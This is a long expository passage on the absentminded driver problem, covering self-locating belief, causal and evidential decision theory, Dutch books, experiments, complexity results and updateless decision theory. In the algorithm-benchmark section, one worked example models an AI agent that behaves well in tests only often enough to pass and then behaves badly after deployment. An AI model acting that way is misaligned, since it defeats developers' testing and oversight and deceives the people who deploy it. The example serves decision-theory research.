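A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, which shares its title with the article by Aumann and colleagues, objects that 0.53 answers the wrong question. The formula counts a trip twice if it reaches both intersections, although the trip has only one payoff. The calculation supports this objection. Only trips that reach both intersections earn anything, so the formula equals twice the average payoff per trip, divided by the average number of intersections visited per trip. Lowering *p* from 2/3 to 0.53 reduces the average payoff from 1.33 to 1.28, but it also reduces the average number of visits from 1.67 to 1.53, so the value of the formula rises from 1.60 to 1.67.

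The answer also depends on the rule for self-locating belief. In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), Schwarz combines two such rules with CDT and EDT and finds that the four combinations lead to different solutions. An EDT driver who uses the frequency rule chooses 0.53. Schwarz's 2008 draft shows that an EDT driver who uses the other rule returns to 2/3. At an intersection, this driver gives each complete trip the same probability as he gave it in the bar, so trips with two intersections do not gain weight. In *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, Schwarz explains that a CDT driver who uses the same rule has no stable answer, because whatever coin he plans to toss, he would rather exit or continue without tossing it.

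Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend 0.53 without relying on EDT. They reject the premise, shared by most earlier writers, that the driver learns nothing on reaching an intersection. They divide the drive into a first period, when he is at the first intersection, and a second, when he is either at the second intersection or already in the disastrous area. Before setting off, he can imagine six possibilities, one for each period of each of the three possible trips, with the two periods of any trip equally likely. When he sees an intersection, he can rule out the second period of the trip in which he takes the first exit. Updating on this by Bayes' rule gives the formula above, and therefore 0.53.

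Milano and Perea argue for updating in this way with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds favourable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The bets are on whether the driver ends up safe, at home or the motel. A bookmaker offers one bet in the bar and another at every intersection, so the driver takes the second bet twice on a safe trip and once otherwise. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3, and at an intersection still gives probability 2/3 to a safe ending, as he did in the bar. In the bar he will accept a bet that wins $6 if he is safe and loses $10 if not. At an intersection he will accept one that loses $4 if he is safe and wins $9 if not. Overall, he loses $2 if he ends up safe ($6 won, $8 lost) and $1 if he doesn't ($9 won, $10 lost). Milano and Perea prove that a driver avoids every Dutch book of this form if and only if his odds on a safe ending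 double when he reaches an intersection.

This result constrains the driver's beliefs but does not settle how he should drive. A driver who keeps to *p* = 2/3 and uses the frequency rule gives a safe ending probability 2/3 in the bar and 4/5 at an intersection. His odds go from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1, so the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from him either. Aumann and colleagues' driver has exactly these beliefs. The Dutch book therefore supports the frequency rule against its rival, but it does not favour 0.53 over 2/3. The choice between those two values depends on whether the driver should expect his choice at the other intersection to change along with this one. Milano and Perea think he should, because the same person, with the same powers of reasoning, chooses at both intersections.

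They accept that the driver's best strategy changes between the bar and the road, and regard this as a proper response to evidence. If he has to fix his behaviour in the bar, he should choose 2/3, and if he is free to choose on the road, he should choose 0.53. They concede that he cannot rationally commit to either strategy in advance, because he would regret the first when he reached an intersection, and the second already looks worse from the bar.

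Milano and Perea also offer a model in which the conflict never arises. In it, the driver may pass an exit without noticing it, and he is unsure which exits, if any, he will miss. When he sees an exit, he learns only that he will not miss both. Missing both would take him to the motel whatever he had decided, so ruling it out gives him no reason to change his mind. This model fits Savage's theory of choice, because the driver's decision does not affect which exits he will miss. But it changes the problem, since the original driver notices every intersection and forgets it afterwards.

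### Absentminded drivers in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested how people behave in this situation, but they first had to find a way to make participants absentminded. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller avoided this problem in a 2002 study by testing Gilboa's game. They put participants in pairs who shared the same payoff, randomly assigned one member to each exit, and had both choose without knowing which exit was theirs. When participants changed partners between rounds, their behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both randomise. When they kept the same partner, they learned to coordinate, with one exiting and the other continuing, which a single driver cannot do.

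Deck and Sarangi point out that a second person complicates the test, because participants may care about their partner's earnings or want to leave the partner a decision to make. They instead made individuals forget by dividing their attention. In the student union of the University of Arkansas, 54 participants used handheld devices to respond to 15 highway maps. Each map appeared twice, and the two responses applied to the first and second exits. Participants had five seconds for each response while also matching letters. In a later memory test, they correctly identified whether they had seen a map for an average of 7.5 out of 14 maps, where guessing would average 7.

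Two of the maps had the structure of the driver's problem. On one, the first exit paid $1, the second $5 and the end of the road $2. 65% of participants left at the first exit on this map, and 77% did on the other. Participants later chose a single instruction, either exit or stay, for both exits. On the two maps, respectively, 54% and 57% of participants had left at the first exit while driving but then chose the instruction to stay.

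This looks like the paradox, but the design allows other explanations. On another map, which paid $2, $5 and $4, staying to the end should have looked best both in advance and on the road, yet 64% of participants took the first exit. Deck and Sarangi call this result perplexing. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, also point out that participants could vary their responses between the two appearances of a map, but could not randomise when they gave a single instruction. The best strategy therefore differed between the two stages, even for someone perfectly consistent.

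Levati and colleagues let 144 students in Jena randomise in both stages. Each student filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and a computer drew from it at each exit. In the planning stage, one urn applied to both exits. In the action stage, each map appeared twice among 144 decisions, and students filled an urn each time. In half the sessions, they had to rely on memory to know which exit they were at. In the other half, the computer decided at random which urn applied to which exit, so memory could not help.

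On all ten maps with the driver's structure, and in all four versions of the experiment, participants on average continued less often than they had planned. The difference was statistically significant in 37 of the 40 comparisons. Their average probability of continuing was 69% of the planned figure when they relied on memory, and 85% when the computer assigned the urns. One map had payoffs ten times the driver's. In the two versions that relied on memory, participants planned to continue on that map with probability 78% and 77%, but continued with probability 44% and 53%.

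These results show that real people are tempted to exit, but not that exiting is rational or that the participants reasoned as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver does. Levati and colleagues asked some participants to guess which exit they were at, and found that those who guessed the second were much less likely to continue. The effect was smaller but still present when the computer assigned the urns at random and the guess was no better than calling a coin toss. Treating a guess as knowledge, which no side in the debate recommends, will also make people exit more often than they planned.

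The experiments do not refute Aumann and colleagues' rule either, since it concerns what the driver ought to do. A driver who followed the rule and knew that he tended to exit more often than the best plan requires would continue with probability 1.

The answer 2/3 had broad support among theorists. Schwarz counts every paper in the 1997 issue as favouring it, although Piccione and Rubinstein say that Lipman and Binmore also argued that a different strategy could be reasonable. Theorists agreed much less on why 2/3 is right at the intersection, and their competing reasons lead to different verdicts in other problems. For instance, in the team problem where "both right" earns more than "both left", "both left" still passes the test that Aumann and colleagues apply to single acts, and it is an equilibrium between separate agents of the kind Gilboa describes. Someone choosing a plan in advance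 would reject it.

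## Beliefs about one's place that agree with the best plan

Aumann and colleagues reached 2/3 at the intersection by combining CDT with beliefs based on long-run frequencies. That combination agrees with the best plan in every decision tree of the usual kind, whatever the payoffs. EDT also agrees with the best plan, but only with a different rule for forming beliefs.

### Two rules for self-locating belief

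Philosophers name the two rules after answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 paper. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes the two main views on what probability she should then give to heads. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her awakenings would follow heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she was certain to wake however the coin landed, so waking gives her no evidence about the toss.

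Under the general thirding rule, the probability of being at a particular point in an information set is the probability of reaching that point divided by the expected number of visits to the whole set. For the driver, the probability of being at the first intersection is therefore 1/(1 + *p*), the long-run frequency that most of the 1997 calculations used.

Double halving starts from complete histories, which run from the root of the tree to an ending. The agent discards the histories that never pass through its current information set and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. It then divides each history's probability equally among that history's visits to the set. When Beauty wakes, she assigns 1/2 to heads, 1/4 to tails on Monday and 1/4 to tails on Tuesday. The rule is called "double" because she still assigns 1/2 to heads if someone then tells her that it is Monday.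 She applies the rule again to her new information set, which both histories pass through exactly once, whereas ordinary updating from her earlier probabilities would raise heads to 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein had defined both rules in 1997, under the names "consistency" and "Z-consistency", and took no firm view on which was right. A driver who continues with probability 1/2 assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection under thirding, and 3/4 under double halving. The rules can differ only when there is absentmindedness, because without it there are no repeat visits to count or split.

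### Why the best plan passes the CDT test

Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 3 states that every planning-stage optimal strategy is also action-stage optimal. That is, if a strategy has the highest expected payoff at the start, a CDT agent that follows it and forms beliefs by thirding never expects to gain by changing a single act at any information set the strategy reaches.

To prove this, suppose the agent shifts a small probability ε from an action the plan uses at one such information set to an alternative. A strategy cannot treat two visits to the same set differently, so the shift applies at every visit. The chance that it changes the agent's action on any one visit is proportional to ε, while the chance that it changes two visits in the same run is proportional to ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. The plan's expected payoff therefore changes by approximately ε times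 a sum with one term for each point in the set. Each term is the probability of reaching that point, multiplied by what the agent would gain by switching there once and following the plan everywhere else.

A CDT agent that uses thirding calculates the same sum when it considers switching, except that it divides by the expected number of visits. It imagines switching once, holds the rest of its behaviour fixed, and weights the gain at each point by the probability of being there, which thirding makes proportional to the probability of reaching that point. Dividing by a positive number does not change the sign of the sum, so if the agent expected to gain from switching, a small shift towards the alternative would have raised the plan's expected payoff at the start. This cannot happen under the best plan, because no shift can raise its expected payoff.

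The driver's numbers show the two calculations coinciding. He always reaches the first intersection, where continuing gains him 4 − 3*p* compared with exiting. He reaches the second with probability *p*, and continuing there costs him 3. The sum is

(4 − 3*p*) + *p* × (−3) = 4 − 6*p*

which is the slope of his expected payoff in the bar, 4*p* − 3*p*². Both are zero at *p* = 2/3.

This also helps to explain the driver who cannot randomise. If he always continues, the slope is −2, so exiting slightly more often would raise his expected payoff. Continuing nine times in ten, for example, would raise it from 1 to 1.17. His wish to exit at the intersection correctly reflects that slope, but the slope poorly predicts the payoff from always exiting, which is 0. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) describe the CDT calculation as a straight-line approximation to the payoff curve and warn that it can give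 unreasonable values for large changes.

The theorem also covers agents that forget what chance did. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2, the agent sees chance move left and wants to abandon its plan to stop, because continuing and then picking left would earn 3. This would change both its current choice and its later one. If the agent holds its later choice fixed at "right", as the plan requires, continuing earns −6 and stopping earns 2, so it stops. Researchers working on updateless decision theory arrived at the same theorem in 2016, in a form that also applies to some problems with predictors.

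CDT does not agree with the best plan if the agent uses double halving. A driver following *p* = 2/3 would assign probability 2/3, instead of 3/5, to being at the first intersection. He would calculate that continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would want to continue with certainty.

The proof also requires information sets to divide the decision points into separate groups, so that the agent's choice applies at exactly the points where it thinks it might be. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a form of forgetting that violates this. A driver might know where he is at the first intersection but, at the second, be unable to tell which one he has reached. With the original payoffs, his best plan is to continue when he is sure he is at the first intersection and exit when he is unsure, which always gets him home. But suppose that, when unsure, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either.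 Exiting then seems to be worth 2 and continuing 2.5, because if this were the first intersection he could still exit at the next one. He wants to abandon the best plan because he gives weight to the first intersection, where this choice never applies. Board's counterexample to the theorem relies on overlapping information sets. Board also showed that an agent with more information may do worse than an agent with less.

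### Why passing the test is not enough

The converse of the theorem is false, as a change to the driver's payoffs shows. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and staying on the highway to the end 2. The best plan is to continue at both intersections. But a driver who plans always to exit knows he must be at the first intersection. If he continues just this once, he expects to exit at the second and get 0, so he exits now and gets 1.

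His expected payoff from the start is 1 − *p* + 2*p*², and its slope is 4*p* − 1. Three strategies pass the action-stage test.

| Probability of continuing | Expected payoff | Slope | Why the strategy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Continuing more often would lower the payoff, and he already never continues |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | 0 | Exiting and continuing look equally good |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Exiting more often would lower the payoff, and he already always continues |

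"Always exit" is a local optimum, better than any nearby strategy but not the best overall. The strategy in the middle row is the worst available. It passes the test because the test checks only whether a small change would have an immediate effect, and the curve is flat at its lowest point as well as at a peak.

In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues proved that this holds in general. The strategies that pass the test with CDT and thirding are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the planning problem, where the standard slope conditions for a maximum hold. Every local optimum meets these conditions, but so do some other points.

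Reasoning about one act at a time can therefore keep an agent at the best plan, but cannot be relied on to find that plan. To choose among the strategies that pass, the agent has to compare their expected payoffs at the planning stage. The loss from skipping that comparison has no upper limit. In the problem where "both right" earns 2 and "both left" earns 1, "both left" would still pass if "both right" earned a million.

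### The matching rule for EDT

Double halving returns an EDT driver to 2/3, because he passes an intersection on every trip and repeats the calculation he made in the bar. In other problems the agent may never reach the information set. But what it would do there cannot affect whether it arrives for the first time, so the probability of reaching the set is the same for every act it considers. Double halving divides by that probability, which does not change the ranking of the acts. The agent therefore chooses whatever would be best from the start, given its behaviour at all other information sets, and a planning-stage optimal strategy always passes this test too.

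Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, used Dutch books and rules for scoring the accuracy of beliefs to argue that causal decision theorists should favour thirding and evidential decision theorists should favour halving. Conitzer explains why the two pairings lead to the same choices. A thirder multiplies the probability of each possible history by the number of awakenings in it. An evidential decision theorist multiplies the stakes by that number, because she expects to act the same way each time she wakes. An expected payoff is calculated from probabilities multiplied by stakes, so the result is the same whichever one includes the extra factor. The driver who combines evidential decision theory with thirding includes it twice, so he arrives at 0.53.

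EDT with double halving is the stricter test. Tewolde and colleagues report that every strategy that passes it also passes the test with CDT and thirding, but some strategies pass only the second test. In the problem with payoffs 1, 0 and 2, only "always continue" passes the EDT test, because the agent considers every strategy for the single information set. With several information sets, an EDT agent can also stay with a worse strategy. An agent that has settled on "both left" will not move to "both right", because that would require changes at two sets at once.

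### Bets that exploit a mismatch

Piccione and Rubinstein found that double halving exposes an agent to what they called a sort of "money pump". Their example has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. Chance moves left or right with equal probability, and the agent visits its information set once after a move to the left and twice after a move to the right. At every visit, it can take a bet that wins $1.10 if chance moved left and loses $1 otherwise. A double halfer gives left a probability of 1/2 and accepts every time. It wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, an average loss of 45 cents.

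The agent accepts only because it considers each bet in isolation, as a CDT agent would. An EDT agent with the same beliefs would see that accepting now means accepting on both visits if chance moved right, so it would refuse. A thirder would give left a probability of 1/3 and also refuse.

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock showed how a bookmaker could exploit this weakness to guarantee that Beauty loses money. In Conitzer's account of the argument, the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet on Sunday that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each awakening he sells her another bet, which costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. A halfer considers all of these bets fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 on Sunday's bet and gains 10 on Monday's. If it lands tails, she gains 15 and then loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 overall in either case. A halfer who follows EDT declines the bets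 offered at her awakenings, because she sees that accepting them would gain her 10 after heads but lose her 20 after tails.

Halfers can therefore answer Hitchcock by rejecting CDT. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) does this, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

Conitzer reports that Briggs proved in 2010 that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are both immune to Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and in variants of it. But Conitzer points out that the proof implicitly assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Suppose instead that she sees a red slip of paper on one day and a blue slip on the other, and a separate coin toss decides the order. The colour has no connection with the first coin, but once she sees red, three equally likely histories remain and only one of them has heads. On the standard version of halving, her probability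 for heads therefore drops to 1/3. Briggs counted this instability against halving.

Conitzer's own Dutch book exploits EDT under any belief rule by giving the agent different information at each awakening. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and sees only the colour of her room. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers a different bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. The table shows her net result if she accepts every bet.

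| Monday's room, then Tuesday's | Probability | Bet before the experiment | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, black | 1/4 | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, white | 1/4 | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The first bet is favourable, with an expected gain of 1. When Beauty wakes in a white room, three of the four histories are still possible, and halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3. A CDT agent calculates that the second bet gains 9 with probability 2/3 and loses 24 with probability 1/3, an expected loss of 2, and refuses. An EDT agent reasons that the white and black rooms are symmetrical, so if she accepts in one she will accept in the other. She calculates a gain of 18 with probability 2/3 and a loss of 24 with probability 1/3, an expected gain of 4, and accepts. She would accept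 in a black room for the same reason.

She goes wrong because being in a white room rules out the history in which Monday is black and Tuesday is grey, the only history in which accepting in a black room loses money. She therefore counts the gains from her policy for black rooms but not the losses. In advance, she would have calculated that accepting every waking bet loses 3 on average.

This is consistent with the theorem about EDT and double halving, because in the setting of Tewolde and colleagues an EDT agent treats its act as evidence only about other visits to the same information set. The white and black rooms are different sets, so such an agent would hold its behaviour in the black room fixed, calculate an expected loss of 2, and refuse the bet. The agreement between EDT and the best plan therefore depends on that restriction. The restriction is hard to justify on evidential grounds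 because, as Conitzer says, it is difficult to see why Beauty would accept in one room but not the other.

### How hard the best plan is to find

With perfect recall, a computer can find a single agent's best plan in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also give polynomial-time methods for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

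One of the 2023 proofs by Tewolde and colleagues shows where the difficulty comes from without relying on absentmindedness. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Chance picks a clause, and the agent declares each of the clause's three variables true or false, one at a time. At each step the agent knows only which variable it is assigning, so its plan has to treat that variable the same way in every clause. It earns 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. A plan with an expected payoff of 1 exists if and only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

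Strategies that merely pass an action-stage test are easier to find. The table gives the results for a single agent, mostly from the 2023 and 2024 papers.

| Task | To very high precision | To moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some plan reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a strategy that passes the EDT test | PLS-complete, if the number of actions per information set is limited | Polynomial time, under the same condition |
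| Find a strategy that passes the CDT test | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that always have a solution. A search can reach one through repeated improvements, although it may need an enormous number of steps. CLS covers searches that move smoothly, like following a slope uphill. Researchers believe CLS problems are easier than the hardest ones in PLS.

The CDT test is also easier to apply. The payoff from a single change of act is a weighted average of the payoffs from the available actions, so checking each action separately is enough. An EDT agent has to consider every way of randomising, and its payoff is a polynomial that may have many local maxima.

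However, these results concern finding any strategy that passes. Deciding whether some strategy that passes the CDT test also reaches a given payoff is again NP-hard, so the problem is still hard when the agent has to choose among local solutions.

CDT and EDT differ more in games with several players. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018), Lambert, Marple and Shoham extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to such games and proved that an equilibrium always exists. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2024 that finding one under CDT is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. Under EDT there may be no equilibrium, and deciding whether there is one is probably harder than any problem in NP. Tewolde and colleagues leave open whether this makes CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power.

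### How algorithms perform in practice

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first set of benchmarks for decision problems with imperfect recall and tested eight algorithms on 61 of them. Some problems were random trees. Others resembled the game Battleship, but with a player who remembers hits and forgets misses. These modeled an AI system that must delete data about people who turn out to be unsuitable for some purpose.

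A third group concerned AI agents that developers test in simulation before deploying them. The agent cannot tell a test from the real world and does not remember earlier tests, so it is absentminded. In one example, the agent earns 10 if it behaves badly after deployment, 1 if it behaves well after deployment, and nothing if it behaves badly in a test. Suppose the developers test it with probability 4/5 and, if it passes, test it a second time with probability 4/5. An agent that always behaves badly has an expected payoff of 2, from the one case in five where it faces no test. Behaving well once would lower this to 1.8, so "always behave badly" passes the CDT test. But behaving well about 55% of the time has an expected payoff of 2.43, because the agent then passes the tests more often and can still behave badly after deployment.

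Gradient ascent will find the better strategy in this example unless it starts very close to the bad one, where the chance of behaving well is less than about 2%. Local methods can therefore do well in practice even though they aren't guaranteed to find the best plan.

Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, was the only algorithm in the comparison that guaranteed the best plan when it finished. It finished on 28% of the problems, and on none with more than about 100,000 points in the tree. The other seven algorithms looked for strategies that pass the CDT test. Standard gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of the slope, found one on 72% of the problems within the limits on time and steps. AMSGrad, a more elaborate version, did so on 98%, after the researchers tried 27 combinations of settings and kept the best.

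The remaining algorithms were forms of regret matching, which researchers had previously used mainly for two-player games such as poker. At each information set, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, and has no step sizes to tune. One variant, RM+, reached a passing strategy on 90% of the problems. On 70% of the problems, it matched the highest payoff that any algorithm found, compared with 61% for AMSGrad and 44% for gradient descent. On a simulation problem with about four million points, all three found the same payoff, but RM+ took 7 minutes, AMSGrad 21 and gradient descent 45.

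On the problems for which the researchers give detailed results, the local methods found the best plan in every case where Gurobi finished and so proved which plan was best. They did less well on some random trees. On one with about 42,000 points, Gurobi had found a strategy worth 0.69 when it reached its time limit, while typical runs of the local methods ended between 0.55 and 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching settle on a strategy that passes the CDT test but is arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

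## What updateless decision theory says

Updateless decision theory (UDT) has an agent rate its options under its prior, even when it is partway through the problem. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the theory on the LessWrong forum in 2009 because he wanted a way for an AI to make decisions without running into the known paradoxes of CDT and EDT. In 2010 he revised it so that the agent compares whole strategies. An agent that considers one act at a time can keep to the best plan without being able to find it.

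### An agent that knows its own program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensor data. It has to choose an output, Y. It cannot choose Y by running S, because the question is what S should be.

Dai's answer starts from what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any program that runs S on X, or runs an equivalent procedure on X, will receive Y. The agent treats the physical world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. If a predictor in that world has worked out what S does, the prediction also depends on S's output.

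The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it works with a list of candidates. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rest formally. Each candidate has a set of execution histories, which are complete records of how it might run. A utility function U rates each combination of histories, E, with one history for every candidate. A component that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition" supplies M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The first version of the theory, now called UDT1, picks the output Y with the highest value of

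Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where the sum covers every combination E.

This differs from an ordinary expected utility in that the agent never uses X to revise the probabilities of the candidate worlds. If the agent values each world separately, a world in which nothing depends on its response to X adds the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore that world without setting its probability to zero. But a world in which the agent never receives X still matters if something there depends on how the agent would respond to X.

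### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a problem that depends on such a world. In a version with a smaller prize, an honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for the money.

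| Strategy | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 |
| Refuse on heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $450. Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Nesov also removes the usual reasons for paying anyway. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract that would punish it for refusing. It will never meet the predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect.

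A CDT agent refuses, because paying now cannot cause anything good. An EDT agent also refuses, because it has already ruled out tails, even though it may regard its choice as excellent evidence about what the predictor would have done on tails. An updateless agent pays, because it still gives each side of the coin its initial probability of 1/2.

CDT and EDT agents would both have liked to commit to paying, but they differ on how late committing is still worthwhile. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by examining the agent at some point before the toss.

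| When the agent chooses | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines it | Commits to paying | Commits to paying | Pays |
| After the examination, before the toss | Declines to commit | Commits to paying | Pays |
| After seeing heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

In the middle row, the CDT agent reasons that a commitment can no longer affect the forecast. The EDT agent commits because it expects the forecast to match whatever it decides. An agent that thinks it might be a simulation inside the predictor calculates differently and may pay under either theory.

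The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose it is right with probability *r*, both when the agent would pay and when the agent would refuse. In advance, paying has an expected value of 500*r* − 50 and refusing has an expected value of 500(1 − *r*), so paying is better whenever *r* is above 0.55.

The agent in this problem has forgotten nothing, yet its later choice differs from its best plan. The theorem that the two must match under perfect recall does not apply, because the predictor makes the agent's payoff on tails depend on its response to heads. Some writers restore the usual structure by representing the prediction as another decision by the agent.

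### When the best strategy is to refuse

Rating strategies by the prior does not always favour paying someone who asks for money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message explains all this.

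An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because if it pays, it can conclude that there is no scandal and that it loses only $100 million, whereas if it refuses, it can conclude that it is about to lose $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Under the prior, an agent whose strategy is to pay receives the message 99.6% of the time and has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent whose strategy is to refuse. The updateless agent therefore refuses, as does a CDT agent in this case.

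In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, it is the CDT agent that gives in. The researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will crash the market and cost both sides at least $150 million unless the AI sends him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, since $100 million is the smaller loss. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but he would not release it against an agent whose strategy is to refuse.

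### Why the theory needed a second version

Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best strategy overall. In 2010 he found a counterexample. Two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, where one sees the number 1 and the other sees 2. Each chooses A or B. They earn $10 each if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Under UDT1, the copy that sees 1 considers what would happen if S returned A or B on that input. The answer depends on what S returns on input 2. The two inputs differ only in an arbitrary label, so the theory gives no reason to prefer "A on 1, B on 2" to the reverse. If each copy expects the other to choose as it does, both options look worthless, and a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first letter of the alphabet, makes both choose A.

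A UDT1 agent could still succeed if copy 1 were sure that copy 2 would choose B, and copy 2 were sure that copy 1 would choose A. But giving the copies those expectations would require solving the coordination problem first.

In the revised version, UDT1.1, the agent chooses the best map, which assigns an output to every possible input, before it consults its own input. Of the four maps here, "A on both" and "B on both" earn nothing, while "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" each earn $20 in total. Both copies compare the maps and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same map. Each then looks up the output for its own number. In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition now gives M(*f*, E), the probability of the histories E if the algorithm implements the map *f*.

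UDT1 can fail even without ties. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows an agent the result and lets it choose $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. A UDT1 agent that expects to take $10 on the other side will take $10 on this one. It is stuck like the forgetful agent that settled on "both left" when "both right" paid twice as much. A UDT1.1 agent compares the maps and takes $20 whichever side it sees.

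UDT1.1 is therefore the version that corresponds to planning-stage optimality. It gives the absentminded driver the answer he reached in the bar. If his input at each intersection includes a fresh random number, then under the best map he exits on one third of the possible numbers and continues on the rest. However, UDT1.1 requires a larger search than UDT1. With ten possible inputs and two outputs, it compares 1,024 maps, while UDT1 compares two options when it has to act.

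### How an updateless agent uses information

Despite its name, an updateless agent can act on evidence. It follows a map from inputs to outputs, and the best map often prescribes different acts for different observations. In counterfactual mugging, the agent hands over $100 only when the predictor asks for it under the stated terms. If a stranger who has predicted nothing asks for $100, the agent keeps its money, because being willing to pay would gain it nothing in other possible situations.

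Dai gives an example in which the theory reproduces Bayesian updating. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, without replacement, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The map with the best average score over all possible orders gives 1/2 on the first draw, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same probabilities a Bayesian would state. The agent's answer after seeing a red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with a red ball, so the other orders don't affect which answer is best.

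The two methods give different answers when someone rewards or punishes the agent in one situation for what it would do in another. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a second being, "No-mega", who gives a prize to anyone who would have refused to pay the mugger. Suppose this prize is also $1,000, and the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of the mugger is *p*. The strategy of paying is then worth $450(1 − *p*), and refusing is worth $1,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%.

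An updateless agent that has met the mugger and seen heads still uses this calculation. It knows which being it has met, and its strategy can treat the two differently. But if it had met the other being, its willingness to pay the mugger would have lost it the prize, so it still counts that possibility even though it now knows it to be false. The quality of its answer therefore depends on the prior it started with.

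### Four claims in one theory

AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, reduces the theory to one instruction, which is to choose the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility. "Unconditional" means that the agent does not first discard the possibilities its observations have ruled out. This summary deliberately leaves out uncertainty about mathematics, which was part of Dai's original proposal. The full theory combines four claims that a person could accept or reject separately:

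1. An agent should rate strategies by their expected payoff under its prior.
2. It should act on the best strategy when the time comes, even if it never bound itself to do so.
3. When it rates a strategy, it should count the effects of being predicted or copied.
4. It should treat uncertainty about logic and mathematics in the same way as uncertainty about a coin toss.

The driver in the bar rates strategies by the prior, and game theorists do the same when players in a Bayesian game choose strategies before they learn their private information. This standard does not require an account of what would follow if the agent's program gave another output, because an ordinary decision tree already specifies where each strategy leads and with what probability.

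**Acting without a commitment.** CDT and EDT agents can agree that paying is the better strategy in counterfactual mugging, and would commit to it if they could do so in time. Under UDT, an agent should pay even if it never made that commitment. This goes further than the principle Piccione and Rubinstein discussed, under which the driver should keep to his plan unless his information or preferences have changed. The agent that sees heads has learned something relevant, and pays anyway. Dai has suggested thinking of probabilities as how much an agent cares about each possible world. On that reading, an agent that has seen heads still cares about what happens on tails. Critics deny that having a good plan is by itself a reason to follow it. This dispute is about what rationality requires, so a better theory of programs and their outputs would not resolve it.

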